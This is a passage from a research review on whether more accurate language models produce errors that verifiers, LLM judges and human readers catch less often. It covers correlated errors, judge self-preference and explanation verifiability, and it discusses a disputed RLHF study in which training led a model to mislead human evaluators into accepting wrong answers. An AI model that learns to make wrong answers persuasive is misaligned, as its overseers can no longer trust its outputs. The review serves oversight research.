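If the verifier correctly answers half of the questions the generator got wrong and picks at random among the three wrong options on the rest, it catches 83% of the generator's errors. If it instead picks the generator's wrong answer on 60% of the rest, it catches 70%.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when both are wrong. Across 71 models on HELM, a Stanford leaderboard, the average was 60%, compared with 33% for random choices. Across 349 models on a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a model-sharing platform, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random choices.

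More accurate models were more likely to give the same wrong answer as each other, even after the researchers accounted for which company had made them. According to their regression for HELM, two models of average accuracy from different companies agree on about 60% of the questions that both get wrong, compared with about 74% for two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average. On the Hugging Face data, the corresponding increase is only about 5 percentage points.

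Wrong answer keys could cause some of this increase. Suppose 20 questions have faulty keys and every model answers them correctly, so all the models are marked wrong for the same answer. Suppose also that when two models both make a real mistake on a question, they give the same wrong answer half the time. If two weak models are marked wrong on the same 300 questions, they agree on the 20 with faulty keys and on 140 of the other 280, or 53% in all. If two strong models are marked wrong on the same 60 questions, they agree on the 20 with faulty keys and on 20 of the other 40, or 67%. The difference comes entirely from the faulty keys and is about as large as the increase on HELM.

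Faulty answer keys don't explain all shared errors. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) examined Fermi estimation, in which a model makes a rough guess at a quantity that is hard to look up. The estimates of 15 small models tended to miss in the same direction on the same questions. An audit flagged 5.5% of the answers in the key as possibly wrong, but removing them changed the models' average error on a question by only about 5%. Errors from different models correlated at 0.59, so averaging 30 estimates was about as useful as averaging 1.65 independent ones. The study confirms that models share real errors, but it doesn't show that more accurate models share more of them.

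Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested the link with accuracy using a different measure. They compared how often two models agree with how often two unrelated models of the same accuracy would agree by chance:

$$\kappa=\frac{\text{observed agreement}-\text{chance agreement}}{1-\text{chance agreement}}$$

For example, two unrelated models that are each right on 80% of four-option questions would agree about 65% of the time. If two real models with that accuracy agree on 80% of the questions, κ is about 0.42. (The full version uses the probability that each model gives to every option.)

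The researchers sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. Similarity, measured by κ, rose strongly with accuracy on both MMLU-Pro and BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. It was only slightly higher on harder questions, so the researchers doubt that difficulty explains the trend. However, κ also rises when two models get the same easy questions right, which doesn't make their errors harder to catch. Kim and colleagues' measure avoids this problem because it is based only on questions that both models get wrong. Both measures rise with accuracy, so the trend is probably real, but both studies used only multiple-choice questions and neither rules out the effect of faulty answer keys.

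Models tend to grade answers more generously when they come from similar models. Goel and colleagues had nine models grade written answers from 39 others without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B as correct but only 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, even though Llama scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% to 41%). Among models of equal accuracy, all nine judges tended to give higher marks to those more similar to themselves, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.65.

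Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for marking the others. This overstated the accuracy of models less accurate than the judge, because an error counted as correct whenever the judge had made the same one. It understated the accuracy of models more accurate than the judge, because their correct answers counted as wrong whenever the judge had answered incorrectly. Marking this way therefore makes the difference between a weak and a strong model look too small.

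Similarity could also explain part of what Zhou and colleagues observed. If accurate models share more errors, a strong verifier's detection rate should fall more than a weak one's as the generator gets stronger. In their experiment, GPT-4o lost much of its advantage over Qwen2.5-7B as generators improved, and on the ordinary-language questions it caught a smaller share of the strongest generator's errors than Qwen2.5-7B did. But weak verifiers also caught fewer errors from strong generators, so shared mistakes can't be the whole explanation. Greater similarity also doesn't have to make checking worse overall if the verifier is more accurate. In the formula above, raising s from 0.60 to 0.74 lowers the detection rate from 70% to 63%, but a verifier accurate enough to raise q from 0.5 to 0.6 brings it back to 70%.

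### Choosing a different checker

If similar models share mistakes, a verifier from another developer should catch more of them. Lu, Teehan and colleagues tested this with 37 models on nine tasks. Each verifier judged its own answers, answers from its own family (such as other Qwen3 models), and answers from other families. Verifiers that were more accurate at solving problems accepted a larger share of the wrong answers from themselves and their own families, but a slightly smaller share of those from other families.

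These results have two possible causes, which the experiment can't fully separate. A strong verifier may accept errors from models in its own family because their reasoning is similar to its own. But the other models in a strong model's family also tend to be strong, so a strong verifier checking its own family is usually checking strong generators, whose errors are harder to catch anyway. More directly, verification improved results less as the generator's and verifier's answers became more similar.

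Model family is only a rough guide to how similar two models are. On HELM, two models from the same company agreed in their errors only about 2 points more often than models from different companies. In the Fermi experiment, small models were not measurably more alike within a family than across families. A developer who wants an independent checker would do better to measure how often the checker and the model it checks make the same mistakes on questions with known answers.

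Adding more models doesn't guarantee independent errors either. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote was right on only 84.3% of the questions, less than the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4%.

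### Does checking let a weaker model catch up?

Since weak models' errors are easier to catch, a checker should improve their results more. To test this, Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o check all 64 of a model's answers to each problem, kept only the answers it accepted, and measured the share of those that were right. On 181 fairly easy mathematics problems, this filtering narrowed Gemma2-9B's gap with the larger Gemma2-27B from 10.3 percentage points to 2.5.

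On the problems where the effect was clearest, filtering answers with GPT-4o removed about three quarters of the difference between the smaller and larger models, though the larger model was still ahead. Across all the problems in each area, filtering usually closed 30% to 50% of the difference between a weaker and a stronger model. Weak-to-medium generators gained the most because they made errors that GPT-4o could recognise and also gave enough right answers. The weakest generators gained less because they produced few right answers to keep. For strong generators, the gain never exceeded about 10 points.

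A checker can still make a small model good enough for a particular job. On the same 181 problems, Qwen3-4B alone was right 93.8% of the time and GPT-4o alone 95.2%. When GPT-4o checked Qwen3-4B's answers, 95.4% of the answers it accepted were right. GPT-4o wrote an average of 193 tokens (word fragments) per check, compared with 482 when it solved a problem itself.

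## Do a more accurate model's explanations help a reader spot its errors?

Models usually give written reasoning with their answers, which can help a reader find the wrong step or lead the reader to accept a wrong answer. The verifiers in the experiments above read whole solutions, so their detection rates don't show how much the explanations contributed. Zhu and colleagues measured this by having readers judge each answer with and without its explanation.

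### Judging an answer with and without its explanation

In the first condition, the reader sees only the question and the final answer, and judges whether the answer is right. These judgements sort the answers into four cells: right answers that the reader accepted, right answers that the reader rejected, and the same two cells for wrong answers. In the second condition, the reader also sees the explanation. The score for each cell is the share of its answers that the reader now judges correctly, and balanced verifiability, or v_bal, is the average of the four scores:

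$$v_{\text{bal}}=\tfrac{1}{4}\left(v_{\text{right, accepted}}+v_{\text{right, rejected}}+v_{\text{wrong, rejected}}+v_{\text{wrong, accepted}}\right)$$

Suppose a model gives 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones, with these results:

| Answer | Judgement without the explanation | Number of answers | Judged correctly with the explanation | Cell score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Accepted | 60 | 57 | 0.95 |
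| Right | Rejected | 20 | 14 | 0.70 |
| Wrong | Rejected | 12 | 9 | 0.75 |
| Wrong | Accepted | 8 | 2 | 0.25 |

With the explanations, the reader judges 82 of the 100 answers correctly, up from 72, but catches only 11 of the 20 errors, down from 12. The average of the last column, about 0.66, weights the four cells equally, so the 20 wrong answers count as much as the 80 right ones. A reader who accepts every answer that comes with an explanation scores 0.5, as does one who ignores the explanations and repeats every earlier judgement.

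Equal weights also make v_bal sensitive to small cells. One more caught error in the last row would raise it by 0.031, while one more correct judgement in the first row would raise it by 0.004.

### Seven models on five benchmarks

Zhu and colleagues computed v_bal for seven models on 200 questions from each of five benchmarks. GSM8K and MATH500, a set of competition problems, test mathematics. MMLU, its harder successor MMLU-Pro, and TruthfulQA test factual knowledge, and TruthfulQA concentrates on questions that models tend to answer confidently and wrongly. Three small commercial models acted as the readers: GPT-4.1-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The correlations below follow from the published figures:

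| Benchmark | Lowest and highest accuracy | Lowest and highest v_bal | Correlation of accuracy with v_bal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 75.4% and 97.8% | 0.57 and 0.80 | −0.81 |
| MATH500 | 32.9% and 98.5% | 0.52 and 0.83 | −0.58 |
| MMLU | 56.3% and 83.3% | 0.54 and 0.65 | −0.74 |
| MMLU-Pro | 28.6% and 80.0% | 0.62 and 0.70 | −0.69 |
| TruthfulQA | 39.0% and 83.3% | 0.55 and 0.67 | −0.82 |

The more accurate models tend to have lower v_bal on every benchmark, but the correlation is statistically significant only on GSM8K and TruthfulQA. With seven models, it has to be stronger than about −0.75 to be significant. The trend also has clear exceptions, such as Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which solved 90.3% of the MATH500 problems but had the highest v_bal on that benchmark.

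Model size alone doesn't explain the pattern. Zhu and colleagues count Qwen3 among the frontier models, but the version they used has 8 billion parameters, about as many as each of their three weakest models. It solved 98.0% of the MATH500 problems and had the lowest v_bal on that benchmark.

Most of the difference between strong and weak models comes from wrong answers. In this table, each rate is the average of the two cells for right answers or the two for wrong ones:

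| Benchmark and model | Accuracy | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | v_bal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Llama 3.1 8B | 77.9% | 0.93 | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| GSM8K, DeepSeek-V3 | 95.9% | 0.97 | 0.17 | 0.57 |
| MMLU-Pro, OLMo2-7B | 28.6% | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| MMLU-Pro, DeepSeek-V3 | 79.4% | 0.96 | 0.28 | 0.62 |

On GSM8K, the readers accepted nearly all the right answers from both models but were far worse at rejecting DeepSeek-V3's wrong answers than OLMo2-7B's. On MMLU-Pro, they generally distrusted OLMo2-7B's explanations, so they caught most of its errors but also rejected many of its right answers. They believed DeepSeek-V3 almost regardless of whether it was right. These tendencies nearly cancel out in v_bal, which differs by only 0.06 between the models. For a user who worries mainly about uncaught errors, the models are very different, because the readers missed a much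 larger share of DeepSeek-V3's errors.

### How many errors are behind the scores?

DeepSeek-V3 solved 98.5% of the MATH500 problems, which would leave three wrong answers if it answered each of the 200 questions once. Zhu and colleagues don't report how many answers fell into each cell, but one of their figures sets a lower limit. For the wrong answers that readers had accepted without an explanation, DeepSeek-V3's score is 0.014. If three readers each judge n answers, the smallest average above zero that they can produce is

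$$\frac{1}{3n}$$

A value of 0.014 is possible only if at least one reader had 23 or more answers in that cell, so the researchers must have tested several answers to each question. Even so, if DeepSeek-V3 failed the same questions every time, all its errors could come from as few as three questions.

The knowledge benchmarks don't have this problem, because even the most accurate model got at least about 17% of the questions wrong. The negative trend appears there too, so it doesn't depend on a few mathematics questions.

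The scores also vary between experiments. The paper gives v_bal values of 0.839, 0.788 and 0.757 for the same finished model, Tulu3.1-8B, on GSM8K. That spread is about as wide as the gap between the best and worst of the seven models on MMLU-Pro, but much too small to account for the gap of more than 0.2 on GSM8K.

A strong model's errors tend to be on harder questions, and v_bal controls for this only partly. It sorts answers by the reader's first judgement, which separates easy-to-judge answers from hard ones, but each group can still contain a wide range of questions. Zhu and colleagues didn't limit the comparison to questions that the models all got wrong, so we can't use their results to separate the effect of a more persuasive explanation from that of a harder question.

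Faulty answer keys could explain much of the result on GSM8K. If readers reject 68% of real errors from both Llama 3.1 8B and DeepSeek-V3, and 3% of right answers, then about 78% of DeepSeek-V3's recorded errors would have to be right answers marked wrong for readers to reject only 17% of them, since (0.68 − 0.17) / (0.68 − 0.03) ≈ 0.78. That is only about three in every hundred GSM8K questions, which is plausible for a benchmark with known labelling problems. DeepSeek-V3 made several times as many errors on the knowledge benchmarks, so faulty keys would have to be far more common there to have the same effect.

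The grading program could have a similar effect, because it marked a multiple-choice response wrong if it couldn't find the chosen letter. A right answer in an unusual format would count as an error that readers missed. Grok-4, a frontier model from xAI, scored 71.6% on MMLU, almost the same as the much smaller Qwen3-8B. Formatting problems might be one reason for Grok-4's low score, but Zhu and colleagues don't report how often they occurred.

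Readers could reason for up to 256 tokens before deciding when they had no explanation, but had to answer yes or no immediately when they had one. v_bal therefore measures how well an explanation substitutes for the reader's own reasoning. A reader who could also reason about the explanation might catch more errors.

A better-controlled experiment would use questions to which a strong and a weak model gave the same wrong answer. Readers would see each model's explanation for that answer, so only the explanations would differ.

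Zhu and colleagues ran one comparison within single models. Each model gave five answers to a question, and the researchers kept the one it rated most likely to be true. On MATH500, this raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy by 4.0 percentage points and lowered its v_bal by 0.050. It raised Tulu3.1-8B's accuracy by 8.8 points and left its v_bal almost unchanged. On MMLU-Pro, it raised OLMo2-7B's accuracy by 6.2 points and its v_bal by 0.060. Higher accuracy therefore doesn't reliably bring better or worse explanations.

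### Four stages of training

Zhu and colleagues also followed Tulu3.1-8B and OLMo2-7B through training. Both start as a base model, which has only learned to continue text. It then learns from example answers (supervised fine-tuning) and from pairs of answers of which one is marked as better (preference optimisation), before the developers release a final version. These are the results for Tulu3.1-8B on GSM8K:

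| Stage | Accuracy | Score on wrong answers rejected without the explanation | Score on wrong answers accepted without it | v_bal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 32.4% | 0.897 | 0.703 | 0.737 |
| Example answers | 65.9% | 0.872 | 0.717 | 0.854 |
| Preference optimisation | 82.2% | 0.824 | 0.602 | 0.823 |
| Final version | 88.2% | 0.830 | 0.656 | 0.839 |

On all four benchmarks the researchers used for this test, v_bal rose by 0.05 to 0.13 between the base and final versions of both models, which doesn't really support their description of it as stagnant during training. The readers' ability to catch errors did stay flat. Across the eight combinations of model and benchmark, the average score on wrong answers fell by only 0.014, and almost all of the gain in v_bal came from readers accepting more of the right answers.

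Preference optimisation is the only stage that seems to have made errors harder to catch. Zhu and colleagues emphasise the largest fall they found, from 0.717 to 0.602 in the table. That fall is hard to interpret alone, because different parts of the paper give the same score for the final version of Tulu3.1-8B as 0.656, 0.506 or 0.424. The direction of the change is more convincing than its size, since 14 of the 16 scores for wrong answers fell at this stage. The average change across all 16 was a fall of about 0.04.

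Zhu and colleagues suggest that preference optimisation makes every explanation more fluent and so removes signs that would have alerted a reader to errors. They didn't test this directly. Accuracy also rose at this stage, so the selection effect could have lowered the scores too.

### Better wording didn't help, but new information did

Zhu and colleagues tested whether rewriting explanations could expose errors that fluent writing might hide. They had a model rewrite explanations from Llama 3.1 8B, Tulu3.1-8B and OLMo2-7B as numbered steps, in a more formal style, or in a simpler style without repetition, keeping the final answers unchanged. All three styles lowered v_bal for every model on GSM8K, and the effects elsewhere were small or inconsistent.

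The simpler version lowered v_bal the most, by up to 0.080. Readers became much worse at recognising wrong GSM8K answers that they had accepted without an explanation. The repetition may have contained slips and contradictions that revealed the errors, but the researchers didn't check this.

Hedging was no better. The researchers ranked each model's answers by its confidence and rewrote the least confident ones to sound unsure. If the model could recognise its likely errors, hedging only some answers should have worked best. In most cases, hedging all or none of them worked best, and the improvement was usually below 0.02. This fits the earlier finding that models often repeat the same mistakes with full confidence.

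Two methods that added information did work. In mathematics, a model compared the explanation with several other attempts at the same problem, noted where they disagreed, and rewrote the explanation to point out the doubtful steps. This raised v_bal by 0.024 to 0.083 for all three models on both mathematics benchmarks.

The same method failed on factual questions, lowering v_bal on TruthfulQA by 0.069 for Tulu3.1-8B and 0.027 for OLMo2-7B. Several attempts at a factual question may all repeat the same false claim, which leaves no disagreement to point out.

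For factual questions, the researchers split each explanation into separate claims and had a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, check them. They added a note after each claim that it judged false or couldn't verify. This raised v_bal by 0.026 to 0.086 for all three models on MMLU and TruthfulQA. Because the notes came from a stronger model, the gain doesn't show that the original models explained themselves better. The researchers also tested both methods only on the three weakest models, so it is unclear how well they would work on stronger models, whose errors are more convincing.

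### Do people read like the model readers?

All the v_bal scores come from language models acting as readers. To check whether the models are a fair substitute for people, Zhu and colleagues gave 40 MATH500 answers to 19 undergraduates who had passed a test of mathematics and reading. Each student judged eight of the answers with explanations and eight others without. They had up to four minutes per question and could not use a calculator or scratch paper.

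The students were right 83.6% of the time without explanations and 80.9% of the time with them. With 152 judgements in each condition, that is a difference of about four judgements, or 2.7 percentage points, and the margin of error is almost 9 points. The study therefore gives no real evidence that explanations made the students worse. They were already good at this task without explanations, so explanations had little room to help.

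The model readers did benefit. Explanations raised their accuracy on the 40 answers from 55.0% to 84.8% when they had to answer immediately, and from 85.0% to 90.8% when they could think first. Under the rules the researchers chose for v_bal, the models' agreement with the students was about 0.5, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Zhu and colleagues call this high, but it leaves plenty of disagreement. The students also didn't compare explanations from more and less accurate models, so the central result about accuracy wasn't tested with human readers.

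Explanations should matter more to people who can't solve the problem themselves. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) showed high-school graduates DeepSeek R1's answers to problems from a very difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. There were five groups of 25 people. Each person judged four right answers and four wrong ones, and received a small payment for every correct judgement.

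| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| An argument that the answer is right | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| A summary of the model's reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% |

In the table, people who saw the full reasoning accepted many more right answers and no more wrong ones, so they told the two apart about as well as people who saw arguments for both sides. Only people who saw a one-sided argument accepted more wrong answers. These results are more favourable to reasoning than the conclusion Palod and colleagues draw, which is that reasoning and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them, and that only two-sided arguments improve their judgement. Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so differences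 of less than about 14 points in the last column could easily be chance, including the apparent benefit of seeing both sides.

People judged answers less accurately when they found the full reasoning helpful. When they rated it as helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers and judged 55.8% correctly. When they rated it as unhelpful, they accepted 35.6% and judged 66.7% correctly. A confusing explanation may have helped people spot errors, since most of the answers that came with one were wrong.

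Two experiments together suggest that an explanation is most risky when the reader has nothing to compare it with. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a fact-checking experiment in which people saw a claim, a model's verdict and the model's certainty. Some also saw an explanation of the verdict or of the uncertainty. The explanations didn't increase over-reliance on the model, and participants often used the evidence to recognise explanations that were persuasive but misleading. Palod and colleagues, by contrast, deliberately chose problems that people couldn't check.

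### Which mistakes do people notice?

Zhou and colleagues found that stronger models' wrong solutions contain fewer contradictions and other obvious slips. If people rely on such slips to spot errors, they should also find stronger models' errors harder to catch. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested how well people notice different kinds of flaw. They took explanations of moral judgements about 400 pictured situations and left some intact. In the others, they removed an important step, inserted a contradiction or added an invented detail. Each of 800 participants read one explanation, said whether it contained a factual or logical error, and rated their trust in the model from 1 to 7.

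| Explanation | Readers who reported an error | Average trust |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 15.5% | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 2.22 |

Readers missed most of the omissions and trusted those explanations nearly as much as the intact ones. Omissions were also much harder to detect than the other flaws for language models given the same task. Park and colleagues also examined explanations from six models without planting any errors, and found that omissions were the most common flaw.

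The question's wording probably exaggerates the difference, because a reader who noticed a missing step could still reasonably say that the explanation contains no factual or logical error. The result also concerns moral judgements, where people often disagree about the right answer. It offers some indirect evidence that removing obvious slips makes errors harder for people to catch, but the researchers planted the flaws themselves and didn't compare models of different accuracy.

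The study also varied the tone of the explanations. Confident wording made readers less likely to report an error but had no measurable effect on their trust or on how much they agreed with the verdict. If half of readers would report an error in a neutral explanation, the estimated effect would reduce that to about 38% for a confident one.

### A disputed experiment on training and persuasion

The best-known evidence that training can make errors harder for people to catch comes from *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), which studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, a model learns to produce answers that people rate highly. A second model, the reward model, usually predicts those ratings so that people don't have to judge every answer.

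The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to answer questions about long stories and argue for its answers. Thirty-five people then had three minutes to judge each answer, with access to the story. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with one reward model and from 46.7% to 70.2% with another. In a similar test with computer programs, the share rose by 18.3 percentage points. Harder questions can't explain these increases, because each comparison used only questions that the model got wrong both times. Accuracy barely changed in these tests, so an accuracy score would not have shown that people were missing more errors.

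Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that flaws in the code may have caused much of the effect. By their estimate, the training program cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered from the remaining text. The reward models received none of the story text, so they could favour answers only for sounding right. The model being trained therefore had little chance to learn to answer correctly.

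Chandna and colleagues restored the full stories, switched to the newer Llama 3.1 and made some other changes. Training then raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they cut the stories again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance, and reward no longer rose as accuracy fell. The missing text therefore explains why the model failed to learn the task, but the choice of model or prompt must also have contributed to reward rising as accuracy fell in the original experiment.

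Chandna and colleagues' criticism weakens the 2024 experiment as evidence about normal training, but doesn't change its results for the particular answers people read. They still consider the underlying risk plausible. They corrected only one of the two story experiments and didn't repeat the test with people, so their work doesn't show whether readers would miss a larger share of the errors that the more accurate model still makes.

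## Do more accurate models correct their own errors more often?

A model might still correct its own error when neither a verifier nor a reader catches it. The simplest way to try this is intrinsic self-correction, in which the model gets only its own answer and a request to check it.

### From Self-Refine to reasoning models

In 2023, Madaan and colleagues introduced Self-Refine, in which a model criticises its own output and then rewrites it. *Beyond Output Critique* (2026) reprints some of their results. GPT-4's revised replies in a conversation had a preference score of 74.6, compared with 25.4 for its original replies. Gains on reasoning tasks were smaller.

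Later in 2023, Huang and colleagues reported that models did not reason better when they reviewed their own answers unaided. *Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) reanalyses one of their tests, in which GPT-4 solved 191 of 200 GSM8K problems before the review and 183 after it. When Huang and colleagues used the answer key so that GPT-4 revised only its wrong answers, it solved 195 after the review.

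Since then, developers have trained reasoning models, which often correct their own errors before giving an answer. The errors left for a later review may be harder to correct, but the same training might also make a model better at correcting them.

### Repaired answers and spoiled answers

GPT-4's drop from 191 to 183 correct answers doesn't show how well it fixed its errors. Reitich points out that it had only nine wrong answers to fix, and it could have fixed any number of them. The drop would be the same if it fixed none and changed eight right answers to wrong ones, or if it fixed all nine and changed 17 right answers to wrong ones.

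A review therefore needs two measures. The repair rate R is the share of wrong answers that become right, and the spoiling rate S is the share of right answers that become wrong. If a model's accuracy before the review is a, then

$$\text{change in accuracy}=(1-a)R-aS$$

For example, suppose three models all repair 30% of their wrong answers and spoil 4% of their right ones:

| Accuracy before review | Gained from repairs | Lost to spoiling | Accuracy after review |
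|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 12.0 points | 2.4 points | 69.6% |
| 80% | 6.0 points | 3.2 points | 82.8% |
| 95% | 1.5 points | 3.8 points | 92.7% |

The review helps the weakest model a lot and harms the strongest, although all three are equally good at fixing errors. The strongest has few wrong answers to repair and many right ones to spoil. To break even, a model needs a repair rate of at least

$$R=\frac{a}{1-a}\,S$$

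which is three times the spoiling rate at 75% accuracy and 19 times at 95%. A small gain or a loss from review is therefore poor evidence that an accurate model is bad at correcting itself.

### The accuracy-correction paradox

Li measured repair rates directly in three models and found that the most accurate model had the lowest rate. The models attempted 500 of the more complex GSM8K problems. Li then gave each model its own wrong solutions and asked it, in separate tests, to judge whether the solution was correct, to check and correct it, to correct it with a hint about where the error was, and to review it over up to three rounds.

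| | DeepSeek-Chat | GPT-3.5 | Claude 3 Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 94.0% | 66.4% | 70.4% |
| Wrong solutions | 30 | 168 | 148 |
| Judged wrong | 17 (57%) | 137 (82%) | 15 (10%) |
| Repaired in one review | 5 (17%) | 45 (27%) | 43 (29%) |
| Repaired with a hint | 8 (27%) | 26 (15%) | 19 (13%) |
| Repaired within three rounds | 6 (20%) | 114 (68%) | 90 (61%) |

Li calls the result for a single review the accuracy-correction paradox and proposes the error depth hypothesis to explain it. Under this hypothesis, weaker models make many shallow errors, such as arithmetic slips, that they can fix when they look again. Stronger models make fewer errors, but these come from misreading the problem or reasoning badly about it, which a second look is less likely to fix.

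The paradox could easily be due to chance. DeepSeek made only 30 errors, so its true repair rate could be anywhere from 6% to 35%, which covers GPT-3.5's entire range of 20% to 34%. If the two models had the same true repair rate, a gap at least this large would appear about 24% of the time. Three more repairs would have brought DeepSeek level with GPT-3.5.

Faulty answer keys could also produce most of the gap. If 2% of the keys, or ten, were wrong and DeepSeek answered those ten problems correctly, it would have made only 20 real errors. Its five repairs would then be 25% of its errors, close to the rates of the other two models.

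The gap after three rounds is much too large to be chance, but it could arise even if the weaker models don't understand their mistakes. If GPT-3.5 had three independent attempts at each problem, each with a 27% chance of success, it would solve about 61% of the problems at least once. The same calculation gives 64% for Claude. Both figures are close to the actual results, so repeated attempts alone could explain the results.

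For DeepSeek, three independent attempts would give about 42%, but it repaired only 20%. Its errors evidently tended to survive repeated attempts, as self-consistent errors do. Deep misunderstandings could cause this, but so could harder problems or wrong answer keys. (The first round also brought most of the improvement for Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B in *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026), which tested another correction method on six benchmarks.)

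Li's main evidence for the error depth hypothesis is that 62% of GPT-3.5's errors were calculation errors, compared with 22% of DeepSeek's. But each model classified its own errors, and Claude did so after failing to detect 90% of them. DeepSeek's published shares of 44%, 33% and 22% also can't come from all 30 of its errors, because no whole number out of 30 rounds to 22%. Claude's results fit the hypothesis poorly too. Only 37% of its errors were calculation errors, yet it repaired a slightly larger share of its errors than GPT-3.5 did.

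A model can repair an error that it failed to detect. Claude judged only 15 of its wrong solutions to be wrong but repaired 43, so it must have repaired at least 28 that it had called correct in the other test. GPT-3.5 had a much higher detection rate, 82%, but Li asked the models only about their wrong solutions, so GPT-3.5 may have a tendency to call most solutions wrong, including right ones.

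Li concludes that the hints hurt all three models, but DeepSeek repaired more errors with a hint and had the highest repair rate of the three. The models wrote these hints themselves, so many probably pointed to the wrong step. Tyen and colleagues found that supplying the true location of each mistake helped.

Li reviewed only wrong solutions, so we also don't know how many correct solutions the same prompts would have made wrong. DeepSeek had 470 correct solutions, so new errors in just over 1% of them would have offset its five corrections. Even if no correct solutions had become wrong, GPT-3.5 would have had 54 errors after three rounds, compared with DeepSeek's 24.

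### Errors that a model fixes only in someone else's work

Strong models make few errors, which is less of a problem if the researcher supplies the errors. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) put the same wrong answers either in the user's message or at the beginning of the model's own response, which the model then continued. It measured how often the model reached the right answer.

The test has three sets of errors. One has 286 trivial questions, such as 1 + 1, with an obviously wrong answer. Another has 1,313 GSM8K solutions into which GPT-4.1 inserted a mistake. The third has 448 wrong solutions that a language model had produced on harder mathematics problems. These are the average shares that 14 models without reasoning training, or with their reasoning mode switched off, got right:

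| Errors | In the user's message | In the model's own response | In its own response, followed by "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 91.0% | 49.9% | 95.7% |
| GSM8K solutions | 88.1% | 18.3% | 79.6% |
| Harder mathematics | 62.0% | 20.0% | 50.4% |

The models had the knowledge to fix many errors that they left alone in their own responses. Tsui calls this the self-correction blind spot and measures it as

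$$\text{blind spot}=1-\frac{\text{share fixed in own response}}{\text{share fixed in user's message}}$$

Qwen2.5-7B fixed 89.5% of GSM8K errors when they appeared in a user's message, but 19.0% of the same errors when they appeared in its own response. This relative drop, called the blind spot, was 79% for Qwen2.5-7B and averaged 64.5% across models and test sets. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the average blind spot by 89.3%.

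Among these 14 models, the blind spot is only weakly related to ability. On the harder mathematics, its correlation with the share of errors that a model fixes in a user's message, a rough measure of ability, is only −0.13. Qwen2.5-7B and the ten-times-larger Qwen2.5-72B both have a blind spot of about 75% on these problems. The blind spot is larger in Qwen3-32B (89%) than in Qwen3-14B (64%), but smaller in Llama 3.3 70B (32%) than in Llama 3.1 8B (89%).

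Reasoning training matters far more. DeepSeek trained versions of two Llama models on long reasoning examples that included errors and corrections, and these versions had blind spots 84.1% smaller on average than the models Tsui used for comparison. With its reasoning mode off, Qwen3-32B fixed 4.5% of the errors in its own responses, or 79.3% when Tsui added "Wait". With reasoning on, it fixed 89.4%.

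Tsui attributes the blind spot to training data. In five common datasets for ordinary models, at least half the answers contained no phrase such as "wait" or "hold on", while answers in two large datasets for reasoning models typically contained 30 to 170. To test this explanation, Tsui trained Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 reasoning examples, and its blind spot shrank by 76.0%. Part of that reduction occurred because the blind spot is measured relative to how often the model fixes errors in the user's message, and the trained model became worse at this on two of the three test sets. Still, it fixed many more errors in its own responses, up from 1.9% to 36.3% on GSM8K.

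In another experiment, Tsui shifted the model's internal activity towards the pattern that appears when an error is in a user's message. On GSM8K, this raised the share of errors that Llama 3.1 8B fixed in its own responses from 1.9% to as much as 31.4%, while a random shift of the same size raised it only to 2.8%. Treating text as its own therefore seems to make the model less likely to correct it, although this doesn't explain the whole blind spot.

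Testing with planted errors also has a weakness, because every answer in the test is wrong. A model that doubted every answer would score well, and the test can't measure how often "Wait" makes a model change a right answer to a wrong one. About half of the trivial questions have only two options, such as which of two numbers is smaller, so a model can fix the error by switching its answer.

Models' natural errors were also much harder to fix than planted ones. When Tsui put errors that three small models had made into a user's message, the models fixed only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Some of the source problems were very difficult, and Tsui didn't tell the models to look for a mistake. But the result suggests that the blind spot accounts for only a small share of uncorrected errors in ordinary use, and that fixing most of them requires knowledge or reasoning that the models didn't apply even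 when the errors were presented as a user's.

A model that changes its approach while reasoning isn't necessarily correcting itself, either. In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B visibly changed its approach in 2.5% of its attempts in one test, and those attempts were right 45 percentage points less often than the others. Most of that gap arose because the model changed its approach more often on harder problems. Among attempts at the same problem and stage of training, those with a change were still right about 7 points less often.

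### Which methods help, and what they cost

Much depends on how a researcher asks for the review. Tie, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?*, built CorrectBench to compare 11 correction methods on questions about general knowledge, science, mathematics and programming. Four of the methods can work without outside tools. These are their average effects on accuracy, in percentage points, across the models tested:

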